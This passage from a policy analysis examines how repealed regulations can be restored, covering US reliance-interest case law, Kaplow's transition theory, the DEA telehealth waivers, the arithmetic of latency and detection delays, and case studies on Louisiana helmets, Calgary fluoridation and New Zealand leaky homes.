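Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, gives a related reason for keeping rules stable. Past compliance can reduce what society gains from changing them. Suppose a new type of filter is slightly better than the old one. An agency writing its first rule should require the new type, but if every plant already has the old type, the small improvement may not justify replacing all the filters. By the same reasoning, a rule that was clearly worth having before a repeal may be only marginally worth restoring for plants that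 companies designed during the repeal.

### What courts make agencies consider

American courts let agencies upset people's plans but require them to consider the disruption. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must give a more detailed explanation when the old policy has created serious reliance interests. Davis Noll and Grab (2017), in *Deregulation*, point out that this applies to repeals, so an agency repealing a rule that people have depended on for years can't act as though it were setting policy for the first time.

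The Supreme Court first struck down an agency's action partly because people had relied on the old rule in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 the Labor Department had treated service advisors at car dealerships, who sell repairs to customers, as exempt from overtime pay. In 2011 it reversed this with almost no explanation. According to FindLaw's summary, dealers had negotiated their pay plans on the old understanding. The Court held that the new regulation could not carry the force of law because the department had not given good enough reasons for upsetting those plans.

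*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) set out how an agency must consider reliance when it ends a program. The case concerned DACA, which let about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children stay and work. The department moved to end the program in 2017. The Supreme Court held that the department should have assessed whether people had relied on DACA, decided how significant their reliance was, and weighed it against competing policy concerns. The government argued that DACA gave no lasting rights and was granted for only two years at a time. The Court replied that this might well make the reliance weaker, but that the department itself had to consider the question.

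The most recent major case, the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), limits what counts as reliance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorize flavored e-cigarette products, and the manufacturers complained that it had changed its requirements after they applied. According to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Court asked whether the agency had changed course and, if so, whether it had given a satisfactory reason. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Alito's opinion acknowledged that the FDA's guidance had been long and unclear. The Court still held unanimously that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights Alito's statement that a belief about how an agency will use "its enforcement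 discretion" is not a serious reliance interest.

That sentence matters for recoverability because governments often relax rules without repealing them, by announcing that they won't enforce them. A company that invests because of such an announcement now has a weak claim when a later government resumes enforcement. It would have a stronger one if the agency had formally repealed the rule. *Regents* doesn't contradict this, because DACA gave people permission to work as well as postponing their deportation.

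Engelberg-Nolan (2026), in *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests*, finds it unclear who may raise a reliance interest, what kinds of interest count, and how thoroughly an agency must consider them. For a protective rule, the uncertainty about who may raise an interest may be the most serious, because companies submit comments that put a dollar figure on their reliance, while a family that chose its house for the clean air probably submits nothing. Vester (2025) examines how courts treat people who benefit from a regulation, and describes how lower courts have scrutinized agencies' changes of direction more closely since *Regents*.

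The duty is to explain, so an agency that lists the people who relied on a rule and gives sensible reasons for overriding their interests will often win. The duty slows careless repeals and careless restorations equally. The longer a rule has been gone, the more reliance on its absence the agency has to address when restoring it.

### Kaplow's case against protecting reliance

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that people who relied on a law usually don't deserve protection when it changes, although courts and legislatures tend to assume they deserve some. In Kaplow's view, uncertainty about future law is much like any other business risk, and people who expect the government to shield them from it have less reason to prepare.

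Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares changes in the law to floods. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits from dry years while the government covers their flood losses. A company that expects an exemption from any future pollution limit likewise has little reason to build a clean plant today. Kaplow accepts that people dislike risk but thinks markets can usually handle it. Large companies spread the loss across many shareholders, and other people can buy insurance. An insurer will charge more for a bigger building on a flood plain, so insurance needn't encourage reckless building as free government relief does.

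Kaplow also considers appeals to people's expectations circular. Whether people expect compensation for a change in the law depends on the government's compensation policy, so the government can't use those expectations to choose the policy.

A company that builds a plant with no room for filters, knowing that the next government may restore the rule, is taking a known risk, like someone who builds on a flood plain. If the next government exempts the plant, other companies will learn to build quickly during the next gap. If it announces early that there will be no exemptions, companies will leave room for filters, and the system will recover faster from the repeal. Much of lock-in therefore results from how people expect governments to treat those who relied on a repeal.

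The argument assumes that the change in the law is desirable. If a change is harmful, it is better for people to ignore it, and Kaplow notes that delaying it forever would then be ideal. When one government repeals a rule and the next restores it, at most one of the two changes was an improvement, unless conditions or knowledge changed in between, as they did in the smokestack example. People who anticipated the other change prepared for a mistake. Kaplow wrote in 2003 that readers had often overlooked such qualifications, and partly blamed "excessive exuberance or carelessness on my part".

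Other scholars question whether markets handle the risk. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, notes that Kaplow's case for relying on insurance holds only if insurance markets work properly. Molk and Rowell reply that companies often can't insure themselves against legal change, and that ordinary homeowners' policies exclude some of its costs. They add that a regulator's actions may be impossible to predict if the regulator is trying to accommodate the industry's own predictions.

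They also object on political grounds that refusing compensation is "remarkably effective at mobilizing incumbent industry players against change", so a government that follows Kaplow's advice may fail to pass the reform at all. Compensating a few companies may be worthwhile if it restores an important protection two years sooner.

*Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues that if Congress offers a tax break for a socially useful investment and then withdraws it, people who have already invested should keep the benefit. They did what Congress intended, and without such a guarantee later investors would have reason to doubt the next offer. Repealing a protective rule can raise a similar problem when the government has urged companies to comply early, because the repeal punishes those that cooperated.

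Kaplow's argument is most convincing for large companies, which can spread risk over many shareholders and have lawyers who follow politics. It is much less convincing for the people a rule protects. A family living beside a power plant can't spread the risk to its health, and preparing for a repeal would mean moving.

### The telehealth waivers

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, over the internet. Congress passed it in response to the death of Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who overdosed on Vicodin, an opioid painkiller, according to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). A doctor who had never examined him had prescribed the drug through an online pharmacy.

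In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) waived the examination because of the COVID-19 emergency. The waiver was about as easy to reverse as a relaxation can be, because the requirement was still in the statute and would return automatically when the waiver expired. But the government kept postponing the expiry, as DEA and HHS's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) records. In May 2023 it moved the date to that November, and later extensions moved it to the end of 2024, then 2025, then 2026.

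The first extension included an attempt to limit reliance. Patients who had found a remote doctor by November 11, 2023 could continue for another year, but after that date new patients would need an in-person examination. A month before the cutoff, the second extension replaced this arrangement and covered new patients too.

By then many people depended on the waiver. DEA had proposed permanent rules in March 2023 and received 38,369 comments. In 2024, doctors at 258 healthcare organizations wrote about 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs, and more than 7 million of these, or 16%, went to patients without a prior in-person exam. The prescription figures come from unpublished data that an interested party summarized for DEA, so they are only a rough guide. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) cites a Las Vegas psychiatrist who said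 that a patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours to continue treatment if the waiver ended.

The extensions show the circularity that Kaplow described. A doctor who took on remote patients in 2025 knew that the waiver was due to expire within months, but also that the government had already extended it three times. The patients who signed up as a result then gave the government a reason to extend it again. When DEA and the health department granted the fourth extension, they cited the patients and providers who "have come to rely" on telemedicine.

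On December 2, 2026, DEA published a permanent replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Doctors who obtain a special registration may prescribe many controlled drugs to patients they have never met in person, and specialists such as psychiatrists may also prescribe more tightly controlled ones, such as Adderall. Registered doctors must check state databases for signs that a patient is collecting drugs from several doctors. DEA (2026) presents the rule as a lasting alternative to "recurring temporary extensions", although a temporary authority continues until August 15, 2027. Doctors won't have to start filing certain reports on their prescriptions until January 2032, almost twelve years after the waiver began. Telehealth lobbyists still object that parts of the rule could restrict access to drugs (Vaidya, 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*).

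The old requirement never came back in its original form, although restoring it required no new rule. Reliance is probably part of the reason. It may also have mattered that the waiver showed how much the examination had burdened rural and disabled patients, and that the 2008 Act had allowed for a special registration. The sequence of events isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. But an AI advisor that had rated the waiver fully reversible in March 2020 because it was temporary would have been badly wrong.

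One such relaxation did end abruptly when Medicare's telehealth waivers, which concern payment and depend on Congress, lapsed on September 30, 2025. DEA and HHS cite an analysis in which telehealth visits under traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the first 17 days. In several states, including Florida and New York, the drop was close to 40% or more. The analysis counted visits, so it doesn't show how many patients saw a doctor in person instead or whether anyone's health suffered. Congress restored the waivers in November, let them lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed them retroactively a few days later, according to Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* (2026). ACP's *Telehealth Best Practices Overview* warns doctors that the waivers will expire again after December 2027 unless Congress makes them permanent.

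## The delay between repeal, visible harm and response

When Medicare's telehealth waivers lapsed in 2025, analysts could measure the drop in visits after 17 days. But when a government removes a limit on a slow-acting poison, people may breathe it for years before anyone falls ill, and more years pass before researchers trace the illness to the repeal and officials restore the rule.

### The arithmetic of delay

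Three periods determine how long people stay exposed. Latency (L) is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. Detection (D) is the time researchers then need to notice the extra harm and attribute it to the repeal. Restoration (R) is the time officials need to put the rule back into force. If officials wait for visible harm before acting, exposure lasts L + D + R years.

Suppose that L is 5 years, D is 3 and R is 4, and that each year of exposure eventually causes 100 cases of a disease. Exposure then lasts 12 years and causes 1,200 cases. When researchers identify the cause in year 8, only 300 cases have appeared, but another 500 are already certain to occur among people who still feel well.

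| Years since repeal | What happens | Cases already committed | Cases visible | Cases still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The first cases appear | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 8 | Researchers identify the cause | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| 12 | The rule returns | 1,200 | 700 | 500 |
| 17 | The last cases appear | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

New cases keep appearing for L years after the rule returns, so the restored rule will seem to be failing for its first five years.

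When the harm is detected, the visible share of it is D / (L + D), or three eighths in this example. If the latency were 40 years instead of 5, the visible share would be 7%, and exposure would last 47 years. A faster legal process that cuts R from 4 years to 2 prevents 200 cases either way, but that is a sixth of the harm when latency is 5 years and about 4% when it is 40.

The example assumes that everyone has the same latency, that the number of people exposed never changes, and that each year of exposure does the same damage. It also assumes that exposure starts in full on the day of the repeal and stops on the day the rule returns. There would be 300 more cases if power plants needed three more years to refit their filters, and fewer cases than in the example if many companies kept their filters on after the repeal. Finally, the example assumes that officials start restoring the rule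 as soon as they know the cause, which a government that supports the repeal may not do.

The most important assumption is that officials wait for people to fall ill. If they already know what the pollutant does and keep measuring it in the air, they might decide after one year to restore the rule. Exposure would then last five years and cause 500 cases instead of 1,200.

A review in year 4 would find no cases, although companies would have been reporting savings since the first year. Reviewers could not distinguish a harmless repeal from one that had already made it certain that 400 people would develop the disease. This uncertainty can also favor the rule's defenders, who can keep predicting harm from a harmless repeal for as long as the disease is supposed to take to appear. Penalties meant to stop AI agents from causing side effects can miss delayed harm much as the year 4 review would.

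### How many years of data it takes

D depends heavily on how common the disease already is. Suppose 10,000 people a year get it from other causes, and researchers know this average exactly. The yearly count still varies by chance. If cases are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) is the square root of the average, here 100. An extra 100 cases in the first year would therefore be no larger than ordinary chance variation.

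More years of data help because the extra cases add up faster than the chance variation does. After n years there are 100 × n extra cases, while the standard deviation is 100 × √n, so the excess is √n standard deviations. It reaches two standard deviations, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, after four years, and three after nine.

If only 1,000 people a year normally get the disease, the standard deviation is about 32. The same 100 extra cases then exceed three standard deviations after a single year. In general, the time needed to reach z standard deviations is

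n = z² × B / E²

where B is the normal number of cases a year and E is the number of extra cases a year. Halving the extra cases quadruples the wait, so 50 extra cases against 10,000 would take 16 years to reach two standard deviations.

Even these figures are optimistic. After four years the *expected* excess is two standard deviations, but the actual count will fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. Researchers need about eight years for an 80% chance of passing it. If D is 8 instead of 3, exposure in the first example would last 17 years and cause 1,700 cases.

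### Why real attribution is harder

Researchers rarely know the baseline exactly. If they estimate it from the four years before the repeal, chance variation in those years adds uncertainty, and the excess after four years falls from 2 standard deviations to 1.4. Trends cause more trouble. If the disease is declining by 1% a year because fewer people smoke, the decline removes 100 cases in the first year and fully offsets the 100 that the repeal added.

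Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, tested common statistical models on actual firearm deaths by state from 1979 to 2014. They pretended that 3, 15 or 35 randomly chosen states had passed a gun law, and in some simulations they raised or lowered the deaths in those states by a known amount. The change was equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year if every state had the law, yet most models detected it only about 10% of the time.

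Firearms killed roughly 30,000 Americans a year in that period. If deaths varied only by Poisson chance, a nationwide change of 1,000 would exceed five standard deviations in one year. The models did so much worse partly because death rates also change for many other reasons, and partly because only some states had the simulated law.

Schell and colleagues also warn against trusting the few statistically significant effects. When a model so rarely detects a real effect, the significant results all greatly exaggerate its size, and many point in the wrong direction. They suggest Bayesian methods, which give the range of effects that fit the data instead of labeling an effect significant or not. After a repeal, a finding of "no significant increase in deaths" may therefore be compatible with a large increase.

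Comparison groups help separate a law's effect from national trends. RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) describes a study that tracked deaths for six years after states passed gun laws and compared them with deaths in states that had not passed them. A federal repeal usually applies everywhere at once, so it leaves no comparison group unless some states keep rules of their own. Even then, guns cross state borders and smoke drifts downwind, so people in the comparison states suffer some of the harm, which makes the repeal look safer than it is.

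RAND's *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* advises researchers to justify the period over which they assume a policy takes effect. Six years may be reasonable for gun deaths, but it would miss a cancer that appears 40 years after exposure.

Repealing many rules at once makes it even harder to tell which repeal caused the harm. *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies* (2021) reports simulations based on opioid deaths in the 50 states. When the models left out other policies that states adopted at around the same time, the estimates could be wrong by more than 85%. Including those policies removed the bias but made the estimates less precise when the policies started close together. If several of the rules in the administration's 2026 plan protect people from the same disease, researchers may be able to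 show that deaths rose but not which rule to restore.

Finally, a repeal can remove the evidence of its own effects. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) describes severe limits on the data available to gun policy researchers. If companies stop measuring their emissions after a repeal, hospitals will still count the sick, but nobody will know how much pollution each person breathed.

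### How long asbestos takes to kill

Asbestos provides some of the best measurements of a long delay between exposure and disease. It is mostly a case of late bans rather than repeals, but it shows how long people keep dying after exposure falls. The clearest evidence comes from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Asbestos causes most cases, and the disease usually kills within about a year of the first symptoms.

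British industry used asbestos widely between 1950 and 1980. Mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain during the 2010s, around ten times as many as in the early 1970s, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Deaths have since begun to fall, to 2,146 in 2024. The agency says the disease typically appears 30 years or more after exposure to asbestos.

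Latency varies widely around that figure. *The Significance of Short Latency in Mesothelioma for Attribution of Causation* (Klebe, Hocking and colleagues, 2021) cites many studies with an average above 40 years, and some in which individual cases ranged from under 10 to over 70. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* describes almost no risk in the first ten years and then growth with roughly the cube of the time since exposure, so the yearly risk after 40 years is about eight times the risk after 20. The first example had 100 cases a year appearing as soon as the latency was over, but a disease like mesothelioma would start with only a few cases a year, which makes it harder to detect early.

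Early estimates of latency also tend to be too short. *Epidemiology and Clinical Aspects of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma* (Brims, 2021) reports that in Western Australia, people diagnosed between 1960 and 1979 had first been exposed to asbestos an average of 26 years earlier, compared with 52 years for those diagnosed between 2010 and 2019. The average rose because most exposure happened in the same few decades, and in 1979 people exposed in the 1950s could not yet have developed the disease after a 50-year delay. An estimate of L based on a new hazard's first victims will be too short for the same reason.

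Restrictions take a long time to reduce deaths. At one asbestos factory, exposure ended in 1984, but mesothelioma had killed 37 of its workers by 1996 and 68 by 2004, according to *First and subsequent asbestos exposures in relation to mesothelioma and lung cancer*. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, but Sartore, Stoppa and colleagues (2026) put the peak in deaths from mesothelioma of the lung lining at 2020–2024, in *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)*. They expect 19,092 such deaths between 2020 and 2034.

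The time between an asbestos ban and the peak in mesothelioma varies by country, partly because asbestos use often fell before the ban and old asbestos stays in buildings long after it. *Asbestos ban policies and mesothelioma mortality in Greece* cites a peak in Finland 14 years after its ban. In the Netherlands, new cases seem to have peaked around 2010, although researchers had predicted that deaths would peak around 2020.

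D and R were also long. Brims dates wide recognition of the link to a 1960 report of 33 cases among people exposed to blue asbestos in South Africa. Italy banned asbestos 32 years after that report.

Mesothelioma was also relatively easy to trace to asbestos, because it is rare and has few other causes. Sartore and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4,000 asbestos deaths a year in Italy between 2010 and 2016, of which only about 1,000 were from mesothelioma. Asbestos kills more people through lung cancer, but smoking causes so much lung cancer that the asbestos cases are hard to identify. *Global burden of lung cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that lung cancer began to decline about 25 years after countries banned asbestos completely. The study only described trends, so a fall in smoking could account for some of that decline.

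### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma with any new technology. While it is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, too much depended on cars for change to be easy.

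A repeal can follow the same course. Restoring the rule is cheapest while companies still have their filters, but at that point no one has fallen ill. A long delay between exposure and illness makes the dilemma worse because companies have more time to adapt before the harm is visible.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct, because he thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting better. A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice, such as keeping several options open and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. By this standard, suspending a rule while companies keep their filters and monitors is better than repealing it and letting them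 scrap the equipment.

Croy's main objection is that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge denied that anyone could estimate this early on. If prediction were impossible, nobody in 1908 could have said whether monitoring the air was worth the price. Croy also points out that every decision opens some options as it closes others, so more options are useful only if they are good. An agency that paid to monitor the effects of every repeal, including repeals of obsolete filing requirements, would waste most of the money.

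Croy concludes that people usually have partial knowledge, and that how much they should give up for flexibility depends on how much they know. Repeals fit this view better than Collingridge's. The agency that wrote the rule normally had to say what harm it expected to prevent, so its successors start with at least a rough prediction.

### When a repeal can be a useful experiment

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since the 1970s shows the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Governments have managed risks fairly well, even from new technologies, when the harm comes from materials or energy that they can measure and whose effects they already understand. They have done worse when no one had known that the harm could occur that way. In the 1970s, for example, chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons, already in wide use, could destroy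 the ozone layer. Even the successes often came late, and the article cautions that catching up late works only if nature doesn't collapse in the meantime.

For some rules, then, it is sensible to try a repeal and see what happens. Suppose a state drops a rule on how restaurants must store cooked food, while its neighbors keep theirs. Food poisoning appears within days, clinics continue to report it, and most patients recover fully. If the repeal causes 100 extra cases a year, and officials need six months to notice and six months to restore the rule, the mistake leads to about 100 extra cases. If cases don't rise, restaurants are rid of a useless expense that they might otherwise have paid for decades, because when a rule applies everywhere, nobody can see what happens without it.

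Harm that appears quickly may still be impossible to undo. In the power plant example, the extra deaths began as soon as the filters went off, so the latency L was close to zero, but 1,400 people still died. A short latency limits how much harm builds up unseen, but the harm to the people affected, who did not choose to take the risk, stays small only if their injuries are mild or treatable.

A short trial can also make a repeal look safer than a permanent one would be, because restaurants that expect the rule to return may keep their old habits for a year or two.

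## What happened when repealed protections were restored

Louisiana, Calgary and New Zealand each removed or loosened a protection and later restored it, and researchers measured some of what happened in between. A state legislature, a city council and a national parliament made these decisions, so none had to follow the US agency procedures described earlier. The cases are therefore better evidence about conduct, equipment and harm than about how quickly a federal agency could act.

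### Motorcycle helmets in Louisiana

Louisiana has changed its helmet law four times since 1968, when it required helmets for all motorcyclists. It limited the requirement to riders under 18 in 1976 and extended it to everyone again in 1982. In August 1999 it exempted adults with at least $10,000 of medical insurance. The legislature voted in June 2004 to restore the full requirement, which took effect that August. According to Powersports Business' *Helmets Again Law in Louisiana*, the fine for a first offense was $50 plus court costs.

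The state counts helmets on the road once a year. Ulmer and Preusser (2003), in *Evaluation of the Repeal of Motorcycle Helmet Laws in Kentucky and Louisiana*, report that every rider in the 1998 count wore a helmet, compared with 52% in 2000 and 2001. By 2005 nearly everyone wore one again. Most of these counts covered only 100 to 350 riders, but the changes are far too large to be chance. Helmet use took about a year at most to recover, because a helmet is cheap and many riders probably still had one.

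Deaths are harder to interpret. Schneider (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Motorcycle Helmets and Mandatory Helmet Laws*, gives these figures from the state's crash records:

| Year | Helmet law for all riders | Riders killed | Motorcycles in crashes | Deaths per 100 motorcycles in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Until August | 42 | 1,138 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | No | 57 | 1,381 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | No | 62 | 1,414 | 4.4 |
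| 2002 | No | 65 | 1,563 | 4.2 |
| 2003 | No | 80 | 1,791 | 4.5 |
| 2004 | From August | 79 | 1,917 | 4.1 |
| 2005 | Yes | 74 | 1,843 | 4.0 |

Ulmer and Preusser compared motorcyclist deaths in Louisiana in the two years before the repeal and the two full years after it, using a federal database whose counts differ slightly from the state's. Average annual deaths rose from 26 to 55, which is the source of the common claim that the repeal doubled deaths. Deaths had already risen from 19 in 1997 to 34 in 1998, while the law was still in force, and more people were also riding. Deaths per registered motorcycle rose by 75% in Louisiana by 2000, compared with 18% nationally between 1997 and 2001.

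The number of deaths attributed to the repeal depends heavily on the baseline. From 2000 to 2003, 264 riders died. If deaths had stayed at the 1997–98 average, about 106 would have died, which makes 158 extra deaths. If deaths *per crash* had stayed at the 1999 rate instead, about 227 would have died, which makes 37 extra. The higher figure includes all deaths due to the growth in riding, while the lower one excludes them, even though some people may have taken up riding because they no longer needed a helmet. The law was also missing for more than four months of 1999, the baseline year for the lower figure. Neither figure is a proper estimate, but they show how wide the range is even for a harm that police record case by case.

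In *Evaluation of the Reinstatement of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law In Louisiana*, Gilbert, Chaudhary and colleagues (2008) compared crashes from January 1999 to August 2004 with those in the year after the law was restored, stopping when Hurricane Katrina hit. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the odds of a crash killing the rider, rather than leaving the rider unhurt, were 30% lower under the restored law. The p-value was 0.012, which narrowly missed the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were running many tests. The odds of a severe injury were 38% lower, with a p-value well below that threshold.

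A separate analysis estimated 9.4 fewer fatal or severe crashes a month than the amount of riding would predict. The standard error was 4.5, so the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18. Gilbert and colleagues also compared Louisiana with Kentucky, which had repealed its law in 1998 and not restored it. Fatal crashes kept rising in Kentucky while they fell in Louisiana.

The study used crashes with little or no injury to represent the amount of riding, but a helmet that turns a severe injury into a bruise adds to those crashes, which exaggerates the benefit. The "before" period in the first analysis also includes seven months of 1999 when helmets were still compulsory, which hides some of the benefit. The evidence is limited, too, because the study had only one comparison state and one year of follow-up.

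In Schneider's figures, deaths per 100 crashes fell from 4.5 in 2003 to 4.0 in 2005, which would undo more than half of the rise since 1999. But with only about 80 deaths a year, chance could easily produce a change that size. Comparing riders with and without helmets gives better evidence. Between 1999 and 2005, crashes killed 6.2% of those without helmets and 3.5% of those with them. Part of that gap reflects who chooses to wear a helmet. Among drivers who had not been drinking, the gap was smaller, at 3.5% without helmets and 2.6% with them.

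Olsen, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*, cite an analysis that found Louisiana's death rate did not return to its pre-repeal level after the state restored its helmet law. Almost all riders were wearing helmets again, so lasting damage to their habits is an unlikely explanation. Growth in riding more likely explains much of the increase in deaths, and that growth might have happened even if the law had never been repealed.

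Many brain injuries are permanent too. In the roughly two years before the law returned, one trauma unit in Shreveport treated 43 motorcyclists with brain injuries. Their hospital charges averaged $23,669, excluding any later care.

Louisiana is also an extreme example. IIHS's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025) lists the change in deaths after six repeals, and Louisiana's 100% increase is the largest. Deaths rose 21% in Arkansas and 31% in Texas. They did not change in Michigan after its 2012 repeal, although head injuries became more common. Much of even the Arkansas increase may come from extra riding, because Ulmer and Preusser found that deaths per registered motorcycle there hardly changed.

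The restored helmet law could also be weakened. The Era-Leader reported in an editorial that the Louisiana House had voted 60–43 to let adults ride without helmets again if they carried more insurance and took a safety course. *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC* (Austin, 2026) describes two bills in Congress that would repeal the helmet rule in Washington, D.C.

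### Fluoride in Calgary's water

Many cities add a little fluoride to drinking water because it protects teeth against decay. Calgary did so for 20 years, until its council ended the practice in 2011 (The Canadian Press, 2025). Edmonton, the other large city in Alberta, kept adding it, so researchers could compare the two cities.

Dental hygienists examined second-grade children, about seven years old, in schools in both cities. Between 2004/05 and 2013/14, the average number of decayed or filled surfaces on a child's baby teeth rose by 3.8 in Calgary and 2.1 in Edmonton. If the increase in Calgary would otherwise have matched Edmonton's, ending fluoridation accounted for the difference of 1.7 surfaces per child.

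Neurath and colleagues criticized this comparison because it left out a survey of Calgary children from 2009/10. Fluoridation continued for most of the nine years between the two surveys it used, so much of the increase could have come before fluoridation ended. Neurath and colleagues argued that it had. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues, who ran the study, replied in *Fluoridation cessation* (2017) that the 2009/10 survey had not recorded decay surface by surface, so they could use it only in their other papers. That is a fair reason for leaving it out, but it doesn't show that the increase began after 2011.

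A later survey is more convincing. By 2018/19, Calgary's seven-year-olds had lived all or nearly all their lives without fluoridated water. McLaren's team found decay in the baby teeth of 64.8% of them, compared with 55.1% in Edmonton, a gap of 9.7 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Edmonton's children had more decay than Calgary's in 2004/05, so a lasting difference between the cities is unlikely to explain the gap.

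That margin accounts only for chance in sampling a few thousand children. Each group had just one city, so anything else that changed in Calgary but not in Edmonton would also look like an effect of fluoride. A study of Juneau, Alaska, which also ended fluoridation, has a weaker design. *Consequences of community water fluoridation cessation for Medicaid-eligible children and adolescents* (Meyer, Margaritis and Mendelsohn, 2018) compared dental claims from 2003 with claims from 2012, five years after fluoridation ended. Children had more treatment for decay in the later year, but the study had no comparison town, and claims also depend on how readily families go to the dentist.

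The harm probably fell unevenly. *Equity in children's dental caries before and after cessation* found that differences in tooth decay between Calgary children with and without dental insurance, and between those in richer and poorer areas, were more apparent in 2013/14 than in 2009/10, but the study had no comparison city. *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity* found persistent inequalities in both Calgary and Edmonton, so fluoridated water alone doesn't remove them. The results for permanent teeth were less consistent, probably because seven-year-olds have not had theirs for long. A review based on permanent teeth would have found little harm eight years after the change.

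Restoring fluoride to Calgary's water was slow and expensive. In a 2021 plebiscite, 62% of voters supported it, and the council agreed that November, but fluoride did not return until June 30, 2025. Construction cost C$28.1 million, compared with an early estimate of C$10.1 million. Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *Fluoride returns to Calgary’s taps, but court injunction looms* attributes the increase to inflation and to upgrades outside the original plan. The city also postponed the restart in early 2025 because it needed more time to test the equipment, according to the City of Calgary's *City provides update on fluoride reintroduction*.

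The $28.1 million overstates the cost of stopping. The City of Calgary notes that the old equipment had reached the end of its life in 2011, so continuing would have meant replacing it then. The extra construction cost is the difference between building in 2011 and building in the 2020s. The city also avoided 14 years of running costs, which could have saved it around $14 million at the current rate of about $1 million a year. None of that money went directly to the families and insurers who paid for fillings.

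A child born in Calgary in the summer of 2011 turned 14 as the fluoride returned. By that age most children have lost all their baby teeth, so any decay in those teeth is gone, though it may have caused pain and dental bills. Most of their permanent teeth have come through, and the restored fluoride can help protect them. It can't regrow the part of a tooth that a dentist has drilled away, and a filling may need replacing several times over a lifetime. Dentists can repair most of this harm, but the repairs cost money, and families without insurance are the least able to pay.

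Some residents do not regard those 14 years as a loss. The group Safe Water Calgary went to court to stop the fluoride from returning. People who object to drinking fluoride could avoid it more easily while it was gone.

### Leaky homes in New Zealand

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed instructions for builders with a code that stated how a building should perform. A wall had to keep water out, for example, but builders had more freedom to choose how. Private certifiers could approve the work instead of the local council. In the mid-1990s, a change to building standards let builders frame houses with untreated pine, which rots quickly when it stays wet.

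Over the next decade, water got into thousands of new houses and rotted their frames. The problem became a public scandal around 2002, when a government-commissioned inquiry reported on it. In 2004, Parliament passed a stricter Building Act, which set up a licensing system for builders and tightened control over the people who approve building work. Builders had to use treated timber again in places at risk of damp. The stricter Act came more than ten years after the first law, but only about two years after the inquiry. Most of the delay passed before the hidden rot appeared and people realized it was widespread.

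The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimated the damage for the government in 2009. *Regulating the Building Industry* reports that PwC put the number of defective homes built between 1992 and 2008 at 22,000 to 89,000, with a consensus figure of 42,000. Nobody had inspected every house, so that figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction. PwC used it to calculate that repairs and related costs would come to NZ$11.3 billion, or about $270,000 per home. An earlier estimate was $3.6 billion, according to *NZ leaky buildings bill blows out*.

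By 2011, the government had opened a rescue scheme that offered to pay a quarter of the agreed repair costs. Participating councils would pay another quarter, and owners would pay the rest.

Many owners were too late to claim anything. New Zealand law bars lawsuits over building work more than ten years after the work was done, even if the owner could not have known about the defect. Building Today's *Weathertightness* summarizes where the 42,000 homes stood in 2009:

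| Position in 2009 | Homes |
|---|---|
| Already repaired | 3,500 |
| Probably past the ten-year limit | 9,000 |
| Failed but not repaired, or expected to fail within the limit | about 30,000 |

The owners of roughly one leaky home in five had no legal claim left. The NZ Herald reported that they would never receive compensation, and that thousands of people could not repair or sell their properties. A rotten wall is among the easiest kinds of harm to repair, because a builder can replace it, but these owners' loss was permanent, mainly because of a legal deadline. Even owners who met the deadline often found that the builder or developer had gone out of business, which left councils, and so local taxpayers, with much of the bill.

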